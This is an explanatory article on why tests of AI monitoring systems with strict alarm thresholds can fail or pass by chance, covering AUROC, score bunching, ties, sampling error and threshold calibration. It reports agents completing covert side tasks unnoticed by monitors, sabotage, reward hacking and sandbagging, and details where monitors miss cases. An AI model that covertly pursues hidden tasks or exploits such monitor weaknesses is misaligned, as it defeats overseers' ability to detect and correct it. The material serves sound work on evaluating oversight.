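# Why tests of monitoring systems with strict thresholds can fail when behaviour has not changed

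## What a monitoring test measures

A monitor is a program that checks the work of an AI system for signs of problems such as sabotage, cheating on a task or help with a harmful request. It can be a small classifier, a probe (a classifier trained on the activations inside the AI system's neural network) or a language model that reads a transcript of what the system did. A typical monitor gives each case a score, higher for more suspicious cases, and raises an alarm when the score reaches a fixed alarm threshold. To test the monitor, developers run it on cases whose correct answers they already know and compare the results with a required rate, the pass mark. A monitor can fail this test even when the AI system behaves exactly as it did when the monitor last passed.

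AI companies run such monitors over much of the work that AI agents (language models that carry out long tasks with tools) do inside the company. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a brief from a policy research institute, warns that a misaligned model could use its access to sabotage research into its own risks. In its risk report of February 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, described a monitor on its internal coding agents that raised around 10,000 alarms a week. A second classifier removed common kinds of false alarm, and a researcher read summaries of the rest along with about 20 transcripts. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that by the end of August 2026 the company had extended its monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents. The February report mentions no action in real use that would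 have contributed much to the sabotage scenarios it considers. That is reassuring only if the monitor would have caught such an action, and ordinary traffic cannot show whether it would have. Developers therefore plant known examples and count how many the monitor catches. Anthropic's monitor caught 91% of 187 synthetic attack transcripts.

### From an action to a verdict

A test by METR (2026), an independent evaluator of AI systems, shows most of the steps. METR gave agents an ordinary main task, such as looking up how many votes were cast in an Austrian election, and a side task to complete without being noticed. In one run the side task was to write a set phrase into a notes file. The agent slipped the phrase in among its notes on the main task, searched the file to check that it was there, and then added it again.

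METR gave the monitor the main task and the transcript, but not the side-task instructions, and asked for the probability that the agent was pursuing something other than its assigned task. GPT-5, acting as the monitor without access to the agent's reasoning, answered 0.03. The alarm threshold for this pairing of agent and monitor was 0.12, the value at which 5% of innocent runs would raise an alarm. That value is noisy because only a few runs determine it. The score was below the threshold, so the run counted as a miss. METR thought a person would probably have found the repeated checking suspicious.

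METR reported only the rates at which agents completed a side task without an alarm. A developer deciding whether to rely on a monitor also needs a pass mark for those rates. The alarm threshold applies to the score of a single case, while the pass mark applies to a rate over many cases. With an alarm threshold of 0.03, METR's missed run would have been caught, even though the agent's actions and the monitor's score would have been the same. A lower pass mark would have affected only whether the monitor passed the test, not which runs raised an alarm.

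A monitoring system can also miss a case because the transcript is never scored. When Anthropic searched its records for evaluations in which a model had unexpectedly had internet access, the search left out a set of transcripts that turned out to contain a fourth incident. A test with planted cases uses only transcripts that the monitor receives, so a high catch rate is no evidence about traffic that never reaches it.

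### Counting alarms

Take a monitor that must catch at least 90 of 100 planted cases. Its developers have already chosen the alarm threshold, on a separate calibration set, so that about 1% of harmless cases raise an alarm. They now run the monitor on 100 planted cases and 1,000 harmless ones and get these counts:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted cases | 92 | 8 | 100 |
| Harmless cases | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

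The true positive rate is the share of problem cases that raise an alarm, here 92/100 or 92%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that raise one, here 10/1,000 or 1%. Together, the two rates are the monitor's operating point at this threshold. The monitor passes with two more catches than it needs. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the miss rate, the share of problem cases that are missed, which would be 8% for the same table.

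A pass mark for one rate means little without a limit on the other. A monitor that raised an alarm on every case would catch all 100 planted cases, and one that never raised an alarm would have a false positive rate of zero. Single-number summaries have problems too. *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, points out that F1, a common one, changes with the proportion of problem cases in the test even when both rates stay fixed.

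The counts also depend on knowing which row each case belongs in. Yang and colleagues built 1,505 pairs, each with a harmful and a harmless response to the same task, so that a monitor could not score well just by telling hard tasks from easy ones. For cases of sycophancy (agreement with a user or a cue at the expense of the truth), they kept only questions that the model answered correctly without a misleading cue but incorrectly with one. Guan and colleagues used, among other things, coding tasks that have no honest solution, so a model whose code passes the tests must have tampered with something.

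### Ranking without a threshold

The table describes the monitor at one threshold. A popular alternative, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), uses none. It is the probability that a randomly chosen problem case scores above a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counted as half. If S⁺ is the score of the problem case and S⁻ the score of the harmless one, then

AUROC = Pr(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½ Pr(S⁺ = S⁻).

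Suppose two planted cases score 0.8 and 0.3, and three harmless cases score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. Pairing each planted case with each harmless one gives six pairs. The planted case at 0.8 scores higher than all three harmless cases, and the one at 0.3 scores higher than one, ties with one and scores lower than one. Counting the tie as half, that makes 4.5 out of 6, an AUROC of 0.75. A monitor that ranks at random gets 0.5 on average, and a perfect one gets 1.

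Adding 0.1 to every score doesn't change their order, so the AUROC is still 0.75. But with an alarm threshold of 0.6, the harmless case that scored 0.5 now raises an alarm, and the false positive rate rises from zero to one in three.

A monitor can also have a high AUROC and still miss every planted case at a strict threshold. Suppose each of the 100 planted cases scores higher than 950 of the 1,000 harmless cases and lower than the other 50. The AUROC is 0.95, but a threshold that lets only ten harmless cases raise an alarm must fall among those top 50 scores, above every planted case, so the monitor catches nothing. A strict limit on false alarms makes the result depend almost entirely on the few harmless cases with the highest scores, while the AUROC averages over all of them.

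Real monitors come close to this. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) tested a monitor that picks out high-stakes inputs to a language model. It had an AUROC of 0.957, but with the threshold set for at most 5% false alarms, it caught 64% of the problem cases, short of the 80% Gao had set in advance as the pass mark. Another monitor, for agents exposed to malicious instructions hidden in tool results, had an AUROC of 0.92 on single runs. At its 5% false-alarm threshold, it caught none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe run.

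The two measures can even move in opposite directions. In an exploratory analysis, Gao retrained a monitor to do well when few false alarms are allowed. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, while its catch rate rose from 78% to 81% and its false alarms became rarer. Because Gao had already seen the test results, this shows that such a reversal can happen, but not how often. It is still a good reason to publish both kinds of figure, as METR (2025) did for monitors that look for reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). The best had AUROCs of 0.96 and 0.91, and METR also reported catch rates at a fixed false positive rate of 5%.

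### What a failed test can be about

Suppose the developers repeat the test a month later and the monitor catches only 84 planted cases. Asking whether the underlying behaviour has changed could mean at least three things.

A change in behaviour may mean a change in the monitored AI, which has perhaps become better at hiding what it does. The test can register this only if the developers have the current system attempt the planted tasks afresh. If they reuse stored transcripts, the monitor reads the same text each time, and nothing the AI system does today can affect the result. METR's test used fresh attempts, and the more capable agents seemed better at finishing side tasks without setting off an alarm.

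The question may instead be how well the monitor ranks problem cases above harmless ones. This is why Guan and colleagues treat monitorability as depending on both what the model's output contains and what the monitor can extract from it. Their example is a model that reasons openly in French, paired with a monitor that cannot read French. METR found that when monitors could read GPT-5's reasoning, they caught an average of 80% of the side tasks it completed, compared with 52% when they could not.

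Finally, the question may be about the deployed alarm policy, which includes the score, the threshold and what happens after an alarm. A failed test can then reflect a real problem even if the AI system behaves as before and the monitor still ranks cases equally well. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) kept a probe and its threshold fixed while replacing the underlying language model. In the worst case, the false positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12% while AUROC hardly changed. In the running example, a rise of that size would increase false alarms from 10 to about 150 per 1,000 harmless cases.

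Yang and colleagues warn that too many alarms can overwhelm the people who review them, and the capacity for review is small. In its April 2026 risk update for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic described a newer set of monitors, one of which raised alarms on about 1% of the internal traffic it covered. A second stage discarded 95% of that monitor's alarms, and researchers read about 50 transcripts a week from the whole pipeline. If the number of alarms grows and the number of readers does not, the second stage has to discard a larger share, which may include a genuine problem. GovAI criticises the published figures on this point, because a planted attack that raises an alarm may still never reach a person. The April update reports one small trial of the second stage, in which Anthropic mixed five attack transcripts into a day of traffic and the second stage kept four of them.

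### False failures and false passes

A test can give the wrong verdict. A false failure occurs when a monitor that meets the requirement fails the test, and a false pass occurs when a monitor that falls short of it passes. These are errors about the monitor, unlike the monitor's own misses and false alarms, which are errors about individual cases.

Such errors are possible because the requirement applies to all the cases the monitor will encounter, and the test contains only some of them. A monitor that would catch 92% of problem cases in the long run may catch only 88 of the 100 in the test and fail. One that would catch only 86% in the long run may catch 91 and pass.

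After a false failure, developers may needlessly retrain a sound monitor, delay a release, or lower the alarm threshold to recover the missing catches, which gives reviewers more false alarms. After a false pass, the monitor goes into service and misses more cases than anyone agreed to accept. This error is harder to notice afterwards because the missed cases raise no alarm.

Whether a failure is false depends on the requirement, even when the AI system has not changed. If the requirement is that no more than 1% of harmless cases raise an alarm, a probe with a false positive rate of 15% fails it, and the test result is correct. If the requirement had been only that the probe keep its AUROC, the same probe would have met it, and a failed test would have been a false failure. The same applies to Gao's monitor, which ranked cases well, with an AUROC of 0.957, but failed a test of how many it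 would catch at a threshold practical for an operator.

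## Small changes near the threshold

When a monitor's scores or its alarm threshold shift slightly, only cases that score close to the threshold can end up on the other side of it. The catch rate hardly changes if few planted cases score that close, but if most of them do, even a small shift can make a test fail that would otherwise have passed.

### Score density at the threshold

Suppose every score rises by a small amount δ while the alarm threshold stays at t. The planted cases that the monitor newly catches are those that used to score between t − δ and t. Their share is roughly the height of the score distribution at the threshold times the width of that strip:

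change in true positive rate ≈ f(t) × δ.

Here f is the density of the problem cases' scores, meaning the share of problem cases per unit of score. Lowering the threshold by δ has the same effect as raising every score by δ. Raising the threshold by the same amount loses about as many catches as lowering it gains. The false positive rate changes in the same way, with the density of harmless scores in place of f. The approximation works while the density is nearly constant across the strip of scores between the old and new thresholds. For larger shifts, developers can count the cases in the strip.

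Suppose a monitor's scores on harmless cases follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. One class of planted cases, perhaps variants of a single kind of sabotage, scores 2.3 on average with a standard deviation of only 0.1. The table shows how moving the threshold from 2.2 to 2.4 affects this class and two others.

| Cases | Share raising an alarm at 2.2 | Share raising an alarm at 2.4 |
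|---|---|---|
| Planted, mean 2.3, standard deviation 0.1 | 84% | 16% |
| Planted, mean 2.3, standard deviation 1 | 54% | 46% |
| Planted, mean 3, standard deviation 0.1 | 100% | 100% |
| Harmless, mean 0, standard deviation 1 | 1.4% | 0.8% |

The density of the narrow class's scores peaks at about 4 near 2.3, so moving a threshold there by 0.01 changes the class's detection rate by about 4 percentage points. The density of harmless scores at 2.3 is about 0.03, so the same move changes the false positive rate by only about 0.03 percentage points. The AUROC for the narrow class is 0.99.

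In the running example, the monitor passed with 92 catches out of 100 and later failed with 84. If all the planted cases belonged to the narrow class, raising the threshold from 2.16 to 2.20 would be enough to cause that drop. The same change would reduce false alarms from about 15 to about 14 per 1,000 harmless cases, which nobody would notice.

*Parametric ROC Analysis and Optimal Cutoff Selection* (2026) shows that the change in the true positive rate per unit change in the false positive rate equals the density of problem scores at the threshold divided by the density of harmless scores there. At a threshold of 2.3, this ratio is about 140. A developer who sets the threshold for a 0.9% false positive rate would catch 26% of the narrow class, compared with 40% at 1.0% and 54% at 1.1%. With 1,000 harmless cases, chance alone usually moves the measured false positive rate by more than 0.1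 percentage points.

Mixing several classes in a test makes the effect smaller but doesn't remove it. Suppose the narrow class makes up a fifth of the planted cases and the monitor catches all the others at either threshold. Moving the threshold from 2.2 to 2.4 lowers overall detection from 97% to 83%, which is still enough to fail a pass mark of 90%. Someone who saw only the overall figure would think detection had declined modestly across all classes, when the monitor now misses most of the narrow class and still catches everything else.

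### A measured jump

*Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) reports a jump of this kind in a detector of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a language model produce content it would otherwise refuse. The detector, called MTK, compares the model's internal representation of a prompt with its representations of 1,600 reference prompts, half of them harmless and half malicious. At each layer of the network, it counts how many malicious references rank ahead of the nearest harmless ones. An outlier-detection algorithm then turns the pattern across layers into a score.

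The researchers tested MTK on four chat models and twelve families of jailbreak prompts. For each chat model, they set the threshold so that 5% of about 1,000 harmless prompts from real users would raise an alarm. They used real users' prompts because thresholds set on curated prompts had raised too many alarms on real traffic. They then measured the false positive rate on 500 other harmless prompts from the same source.

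With Llama-2 as the chat model, MTK ranked one family of jailbreak prompts well above harmless prompts, with an AUROC of 0.942. But at the chosen threshold it caught only 11.4% of the family, with a realised false positive rate of 5.4%. When that rate rose to 7.6%, it caught all of them. The difference was 11 more false alarms among 500 harmless prompts and 443 more catches among 500 jailbreak prompts.

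Almost nine-tenths of the family's scores were bunched between the two thresholds. If both groups of scores had been normal with equal spread and the same AUROC, the detection rate would have risen only from about 73% to about 79% over the same range of false positive rates. The 500 prompts all shared one underlying request, so Tehabsim and colleagues also built a set with 850 different requests. MTK caught 11.2% of those at the original threshold, which suggests that the low catch rate did not come from one unusual request.

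Some low catch rates would stay low even if the threshold moved slightly. On Llama-3, MTK caught 0.002 of the same family. Tehabsim and colleagues describe this as a stable miss, unlike the Llama-2 result of 0.114, which is sensitive to small errors in the threshold. A developer who saw only these two rates could not tell which one was stable. The catch rates at slightly looser and slightly stricter thresholds would show the difference.

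MTK's scores also depend on which reference prompts it uses. On a third chat model, Mistral, detection of the same family ranged from 0.000 to 1.000 across random seeds, with a median of 0.303, while the aggregate AUROC stayed fairly stable. Each seed changed the reference prompts, the test prompts and the outlier algorithm together, so the researchers repeated the experiment with the test prompts and the algorithm fixed. They redrew only the references, recalibrating the threshold each time, and detection still ranged from 0.000 to 1.000.

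This shows that the choice of references can decide the result. The differences between draws did not consistently exceed the uncertainty from sampling prompts, so it is unclear whether references are usually the largest source of variation. The seed configured in MTK's public release happened to give 1.000 on Mistral, so anyone who tested only that version would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

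Deliberate changes to the references also had large effects, though not always in the intended direction. On Llama-3, the researchers replaced 200 of the malicious references with examples resembling the missed family, and detection of that family rose from 0.002 to 1.000. A control swap with ordinary malicious prompts left it at 0.002. The targeted swap also lowered average detection of the other eleven families from 0.785 to 0.727. On Mistral, the targeted swap lowered detection of the target family from 0.438 to 0.324 and average detection of the others from 0.472 to 0.095.

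### Coarse scores and ties

When scores are spread smoothly, developers can adjust the threshold in small steps and choose an operating point that suits them. A monitor that uses only a few distinct scores leaves them few points to choose from. Suppose the monitor in the running example gives whole-number scores from 0 to 10, with these results:

| Score | Planted cases | Harmless cases |
|---|---|---|
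| 9 or 10 | 60 | 2 |
| 8 | 32 | 8 |
| 7 | 5 | 40 |
| 6 or lower | 3 | 950 |

If a score of 8 or higher raises an alarm, the monitor catches 92 planted cases with 10 false alarms, as before. A threshold of 9 gives 60 catches with 2 false alarms, and a threshold of 7 gives 97 catches with 50. No thresholds between these are available. If the score of a single harmless case rises by one point, from 7 to 8, the false positive rate at a threshold of 8 becomes 1.1%. Developers with a strict 1% limit then have to raise the threshold to 9, and the monitor catches 60 planted cases instead of 92.

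The wording of the alarm rule matters just as much. With a threshold of 8, a monitor that raises an alarm "at or above" the threshold catches 92 cases and passes the test, while one that does so only "above" it catches 60 and fails. Published monitors use both rules. Tehabsim and colleagues raise an alarm only when the score is above the threshold, whereas *OwlSight* (2026), a monitor for the written reasoning of language models, raises one when the score is at or above it. *OwlSight* also takes its threshold mainly from scores that occurred in its validation data, so if scores are coarse, a later case could quite possibly have exactly that score. If scores are finely spread, almost no case lands exactly on the threshold and the rule makes little difference.

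Plots of the true positive rate against the false positive rate can hide all this. *On the choice of using raw or demographically-corrected scores* (2026) notes that a discrete score gives only separate points, and that the usual curve joins them with straight lines. A monitor can operate between two points only by raising alarms for a random selection of the tied cases. In the table, raising an alarm for a random half of the cases that scored 8 would give 76 catches and 6 false alarms on average, but the monitor would treat cases with the same score differently.

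Software that interpolates between thresholds can report rates that no threshold produces. Xiao (2026), in *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, found this error in the published results for a set of classifiers that look for copied text in the messages of AI agents. One of them makes a single split and so can give only two scores. With a threshold of 0.5, it raised an alarm on 23 of 1,500 harmless cases, or 1.5%. The published false positive rate was 50%, because the code had interpolated instead of counting alarms. Counting the alarms changed the false positive rate for 19 of the 21 classifiers.

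Ties cause a different problem when reviewers read a fixed number of top-scoring cases. If they read the top 80 cases from the table, they see all 62 that scored 9 or 10 and 18 of the 40 that scored 8. They could see from 70 to 78 planted cases, depending on how the software orders the ties. *Ensembling LLMs for AI-Augmented Cybersecurity Software Requirements Generation* (2026) handles such ties by averaging over all possible orders, which gives 74.4 in this example. This makes the reported figure reproducible, but reviewers may still see more or fewer planted cases on any single day.

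Scores are especially likely to be coarse when a monitor asks a language model for a number, such as the 0.03 that GPT-5 gave in METR's test. Sun, Sun and Geng (2026), in *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification*, asked nine language models to answer yes-or-no questions from three datasets and state their confidence. Across 25 combinations of model and dataset, the stated confidence had between 1 and 13 distinct levels at which a threshold could separate cases, with a median of 6. In the median combination, 58% of cases shared the most common level. Many of these scores still ranked cases well.

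These were general classification tasks, and the researchers counted a confident "yes" and an equally confident "no" as one level because their system would accept both. A monitor with a threshold on the probability of a problem would give these two answers different levels, so it could have up to about twice as many. That is still very few for a developer trying to reach a false positive rate of 1%.

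When Sun and colleagues asked the model for three decimal places, the ranking got worse in all six combinations they tried. Rescaling the scores doesn't separate tied cases, because cases with equal scores still have equal scores afterwards. Asking the model ten narrower questions about each case and combining the answers with weights learned from labelled examples did reduce ties. The median number of score levels rose to 228, and the largest group of tied cases shrank from 58% to 3%. This took ten model calls per case and improved the ranking in only 4 of the 25 combinations.

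If the developer can see the probabilities the model assigns to each possible score, another option takes less computation. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) replaces the single printed score with the average of all possible scores, weighted by their probabilities. A model that puts 60% on a score of 4 and 40% on 5 would normally print 4, and so would one that puts 60% on 4 and 40% on 3. The weighted averages are 4.4 and 3.6, so a threshold can separate the two cases. But many commercial services do not reveal these probabilities, and Sun and colleagues could get them for only two of their nine models.

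The endpoints of a scale, though arbitrary, can affect where the ties fall. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini grade the same answers on different scales. On a scale from 0 to 5, it gave the top score in 78.9% of 2,284 evaluations. On a deliberately awkward scale from 6.2 to 7.2, its most common score was 7.0, given in 58.5% of evaluations. Converted to a scale from 0 to 100, these scores become 100 and 80, so a threshold of 90 would fall between them.

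Switching between ordinary scales causes smaller but noticeable shifts. When Kim and colleagues switched from 0–5 to 0–10 on a test of instruction following, 20% of the converted scores moved by more than 10 points out of 100. The model was judging the quality of answers rather than looking for misbehaviour, but a developer who changes a monitor's scale and only converts the old threshold runs the same risk.

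### When a sharp change is harmless

Bunched scores cause no problem if they are far from the threshold. Tehabsim and colleagues also tested windowed perplexity, a simple measure of how improbable stretches of a prompt are under a language model. On Llama-2, it caught every prompt in the family that produced the jump from 0.114 to 1.000, whether the threshold was set for 1% or 5% false alarms. The realised false positive rate rose from 0.006 to 0.060 between the two settings. The result was the same on two other chat models.

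A catch rate can be steady but low. On the fourth chat model, Vicuna, windowed perplexity caught 0.252 of the family at both settings. The rate did not change because few of the family's scores lay between the two thresholds, and it was low because most lay below both.

Developers can check in advance how much small score changes could alter a monitor's catch rate. If no score moves by more than δ, the catch rate can change by at most the share of planted cases that score within δ of the threshold. A realistic δ is hard to choose and can be large. In *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification*, Weng, Li and Martin (2026) asked seven models that process images and text whether an input was unsafe, using 15 wordings of the same question. On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation of an input's score across wordings averaged 0.16 to 0.30, depending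 on the model and dataset. With shifts of that size, a case that scores 0.7 under one wording could fall below a threshold of 0.5 under another.

Spreading scores over the whole range avoids sudden jumps, but it also means that some cases fall near any threshold. *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (2026) tested 11 models for signs of risky strategic reasoning. Raising the detection threshold from 0.1 to 0.5 cut the flagged share from 48.2% to 2.9% for GLM-5 and from 87.4% to 49.7% for a Qwen3 model. The models' ranking hardly changed, so a comparison between them would have given nearly the same result. But GLM-5 would have failed a 10% limit on the flagged share at the lower threshold and passed it at the higher one.

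The same reasoning applies to the distance between a monitor's measured rate and the rate required to pass. In *Finite-Sample Decision Instability in Threshold-Based Process Capability Approval*, Jiang and Yang (2026) took 880 measured features of manufactured parts, each with a quality index checked against a fixed limit of 1.33, and resampled the measurements to see how often each verdict would reverse. The median feature's verdict never reversed, but about 8% of the features had verdicts that reversed in more than a fifth of the resamples. Reversals were negligible when the quality index was more than about 0.5 from the limit.

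Language-model judges show a similar pattern. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) reports that 21.2% of a judge's individual outcomes changed when the researchers reran an identical comparison of two models. The outcomes that never changed were the ones where one model plainly won. But *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) reports reversals on clear cases too. The researchers reworded the safety policy given to four judges, and between 18% and 43% of each judge's reversals were on unambiguous cases where the new wording meant the same as the old. One judge gave the same verdict in four runs, then reversed it when the researchers moved an irrelevant exception to the front of the policy. A planted case that looks obvious to a person may therefore still be close to the threshold, so developers need to check its score under the changes they expect to make.

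## Chance variation between test runs

A test's result can also change when no score has changed, because the test contains only a sample of the cases the monitor will encounter. In the running example, where the pass mark is 90 catches out of 100, a monitor that would catch 92% of problem cases in the long run fails about 18% of the time. Software engineers call a test flaky when it sometimes passes and sometimes fails on unchanged code, and a monitoring test can be flaky purely because of its sample. The alarm threshold adds more variation, since developers estimate it from a sample too. Hardware can also add variation by producing slightly different scores for identical text.

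### The chance of failing

Suppose the developers draw 100 new planted cases from a large supply, and the monitor catches each one with probability p, independently of the others. Take one particular sequence of results with k catches and 100 − k misses. Independent probabilities multiply, so this sequence has probability pᵏ(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ. The number of such sequences is the number of ways to choose k cases out of 100, written C(100, k). Multiplying the two gives the binomial distribution:

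Pr(exactly k catches) = C(100, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ.

With p = 0.92, the most likely count is 92, but it occurs in only about 15% of tests. The probabilities of the counts from 90 to 100 add up to 82.4%, so the monitor fails 17.6% of the time. The pass mark is two catches below the average, which is less than the count's standard deviation of √(100 × 0.92 × 0.08), or 2.7 catches.

The same formula gives the chance of a false pass. A monitor with a true rate of 86% reaches 90 catches in about 16% of tests.

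In the running example, the monitor caught 92 cases one month and 84 the next. This drop could be due to chance. If the true rate was 88% in both months, two tests would differ by eight or more catches about 10% of the time. Assuming a true rate of 92% makes the evidence of a decline look much stronger, because a count of 84 or lower would then have a probability of only about 0.6%. But the developers know the 92% only from the first test, which may have come out high by chance.

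All this assumes that each test uses new cases. If the developers run the same 100 stored transcripts through a monitor that always gives the same scores, they get the same count every time. That count may still be unusually high or low by chance, and repeating the test will not reveal this.

Published catch rates have the same uncertainty. Anthropic's test had a 91% catch rate on 187 attack transcripts. If those transcripts were independent draws from one population of attacks, the 95% confidence interval (a range built so that it contains the true value in about 95% of samples) would run from about 86% to 94%. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) makes a similar calculation for a language model that scans transcripts for flaws in tests of AI agents. With 100 labelled examples of a flaw and a true catch rate near 85%, the margin of error is about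 8.5 percentage points either way. Finding 100 real examples may be the hardest part of making such an estimate when the flaw is rare.

Planted cases are often not independent, which increases the variation between runs. Suppose the 100 cases are 20 attacks with five near-identical variants each, and the monitor always catches all five variants or none. The test then contains only 20 independent results, and the monitor passes if it catches at least 18 of the attacks. A monitor with a true rate of 86% would pass about 46% of the time, compared with 16% if all 100 cases were independent.

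### The operating characteristic curve

Repeating the binomial calculation for every possible true rate gives the operating characteristic curve, which plots the chance of passing against the true rate. (This differs from the receiver operating characteristic, which plots true positives against false positives.) The idea comes from factories that accept or reject whole batches after checking a few items. NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve*, from the US standards institute's engineering handbook, describes a plan that checks 52 items and accepts the batch if at most 3 are defective. Although 3 out of 52 is just under 6%, the plan accepts a batch with 7% defects half the time and one with 12% defects more than a tenth of the time.

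For a monitor that must catch at least 90% of planted cases, the curve looks like this at three test sizes:

| True catch rate | Chance of passing, 100 cases | 400 cases | 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84% | 6% | under 1% | under 1% |
| 86% | 16% | 1% | under 1% |
| 88% | 33% | 12% | 3% |
| 90% | 58% | 54% | 53% |
| 92% | 82% | 94% | 99% |
| 94% | 96% | over 99% | over 99% |

An ideal test would fail every monitor with a true rate below 90% and pass every other monitor. Larger tests come closer to this because the standard deviation of the measured rate is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true rate and n is the number of planted cases. Using four times as many cases therefore halves the standard deviation. For a monitor with a true rate of 92%, it is 2.7 percentage points with 100 cases and 1.4 with 400. The developers would need roughly 500 planted cases to reduce that monitor's chance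 of failing to about 5%.

The row for 90% hardly improves. A monitor exactly at the pass mark passes slightly more than half the time, because a count equal to the mark is enough, and the figure approaches 50% as the test grows. Jiang and Yang proved the corresponding result for their index of manufacturing quality. If the true index equals the limit, the chance of acceptance tends to 50% as the sample grows. A larger test does narrow the range of true values around the limit for which passing and failing are about equally likely, and the width of that range is proportional to 1/√n.

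Developers can also work backwards from the curve, as NIST describes. They choose a true detection rate that should nearly always pass and one that should nearly always fail, then find a test size and a permitted number of misses that satisfy both. Suppose a monitor that catches 94% of cases should pass at least 95% of the time, and one that catches 86% should pass only about 5% of the time. A test with 170 planted cases and at most 16 misses roughly achieves this. Results remain uncertain for monitors whose true rates fall between the two. Leaving a guard band between the pass mark and the limit that matters reduces one kind of error but increases the other.

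### Several requirements at once

A monitor usually has to meet more than one requirement. It might have to catch at least 90 of 100 planted cases in each of five categories, such as sabotage, cheating and data theft. If its true rate is 92% in every category and the results are independent, it passes each category with probability 0.824 and all five with probability 0.824⁵, or 38%. In the other 62% of tests it fails at least one category, even though its true rate is above 90% in all five.

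A developer who looks only at the failed category may see 87 catches and start searching for a cause. Any of the five categories can fail by chance, so a different one may well fail in the next test.

How much the requirements multiply failures depends on how the results are related. If all five always passed or failed together, the chance of a failure would stay at 18%. If no two ever failed in the same test, it would be 88%. Real requirements usually overlap to some degree. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) describes a release check for a language-model application with five limits:

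- at least 80% of tasks completed without an issue
- at least 90% of follow-up research questions handled with their context intact
- 95% of responses within 15 seconds
- at least 95% of safety tests passed
- at least 80% of answers that need sources accompanied by evidence

The developers computed all five figures from the same stream of test records, so one poor answer could count against several limits. Multiplying the chances of meeting each limit would therefore probably overstate how often the whole check fails.

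If the developers also test the limit on false alarms, even the basic running example has two requirements. Suppose the monitor's true false positive rate is exactly 1% and the test allows at most 10 alarms on 1,000 harmless cases. The monitor passes this part only 58% of the time. It has an 82% chance of catching enough planted cases, so it passes the whole test 48% of the time. Developers should expect such failures if they set the alarm threshold to produce exactly the permitted false positive rate and then test against that rate.

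Adding requirements also doesn't make each verdict more reliable. A monitor that is nearly perfect in four categories but catches only 86% of cases in the fifth still passes about 16% of the time. A monitor needs a much wider margin to pass all five categories reliably than to pass one. With 100 cases per category, a monitor with a true catch rate of 95% in every category has a 94% chance of passing all five.

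### Noise in the alarm threshold

The discussion so far has treated the alarm threshold as fixed, but a different calibration set of harmless cases would have given a different threshold and therefore a different catch rate.

METR's test of monitors used a false positive rate of 5%, so only about six of the 120 harmless runs determined each threshold. METR chose 5% partly because a stricter rate would have required many more harmless runs.

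The size of the error can be calculated if scores have no ties and later harmless cases come from the same source as the calibration set. If a monitor raises an alarm at or above the k-th highest of n harmless scores, its true false positive rate follows a beta distribution with parameters k and n − k + 1. The mean is k/(n + 1), and for strict thresholds the standard deviation is roughly the mean divided by √k. With k = 6 and n = 120, the mean is 5%, but the central 95% of the distribution runs from about 2% to 9.5%. With 10 alarms among 1,000 harmless cases, the range is about 0.5% to 1.7%. The relative error depends on how many harmless cases are at or above the threshold, so when the limit is strict, a large calibration set gives less precision than one might expect from its size. With fewer than 99 harmless cases, no threshold based on their ranking alone can guarantee an average rate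 of 1%.

This error matters most when planted scores are bunched near the threshold. In the earlier example of a narrow class, a threshold set for a 1% false positive rate caught 40% of the cases. With 1,000 harmless cases, a calibration error of one standard deviation moves the true false positive rate to about 0.7% or 1.3%, and the monitor then catches 6% or 77% of the class, respectively. If the planted scores had the same average but a standard deviation of 1 instead of 0.1, the monitor would catch 44% or 53%.

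If a monitor has a 92% catch rate and the planted scores are as widely spread as the harmless ones, recalibrating the threshold before every test raises the chance of missing the pass mark only slightly, from 18% to about 22%.

METR measured this noise with a bootstrap, a method that estimates how much a result would vary between samples by drawing new samples from the data already collected. For each pairing of agent and monitor, METR took these steps:

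1. It drew as many harmless runs as it had, at random and with replacement, so that some runs appeared several times and others not at all.
2. It drew the runs with side tasks in the same way.
3. It recalculated the 5% threshold from the redrawn harmless runs.
4. It applied that threshold to the redrawn side-task runs and recorded the resulting rate.

Repeating these steps many times gives a range of rates, and the middle 95% of them form the confidence interval. The third step accounts for uncertainty in the threshold itself. The six highest-scoring harmless runs may appear three times in total in one draw and ten times in another, which puts the 5% threshold at a lower score in the first draw than in the second.

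When METR skipped that step and kept each threshold fixed, the intervals were between 0 and about 10 percentage points wide. When it recalculated the threshold each time, some intervals were much wider, up to about 50 points. An interval that wide would include both a clear pass and a clear failure for almost any pass mark. Even these intervals do not account for the choice of side tasks. There were only nine, and other tasks might have given different rates.

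Recent papers on other kinds of detector differ on whether to recalibrate the threshold in each resample. *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination* (2026) keeps it fixed and states that its intervals cover only variation in the test sample. *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient* (2026), which tests detectors of faulty reasoning on 866 questions, recalibrates it each time. It also keeps the three responses to each question together, so that related responses don't count as independent evidence. On questions left out of the calibration, its detectors had false positive rates of 4.5% to 5.1%.

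If a monitor is already in service with a threshold of 0.12, the developers want to know how that threshold performs, so the interval should treat it as fixed. If they recalibrate before each test, or want to know how well the procedure would work for another team, the interval has to include the calibration. Robin, Turck and colleagues (2011) illustrate the difference in their paper on *pROC*, a software package for such analyses, using a clinical score for 141 patients with bleeding around the brain. At a fixed threshold, the interval for the share of poor outcomes detected ran from 26% to 54%. At a fixed false positive rate of 10%, it ran from about 33% to 69%.

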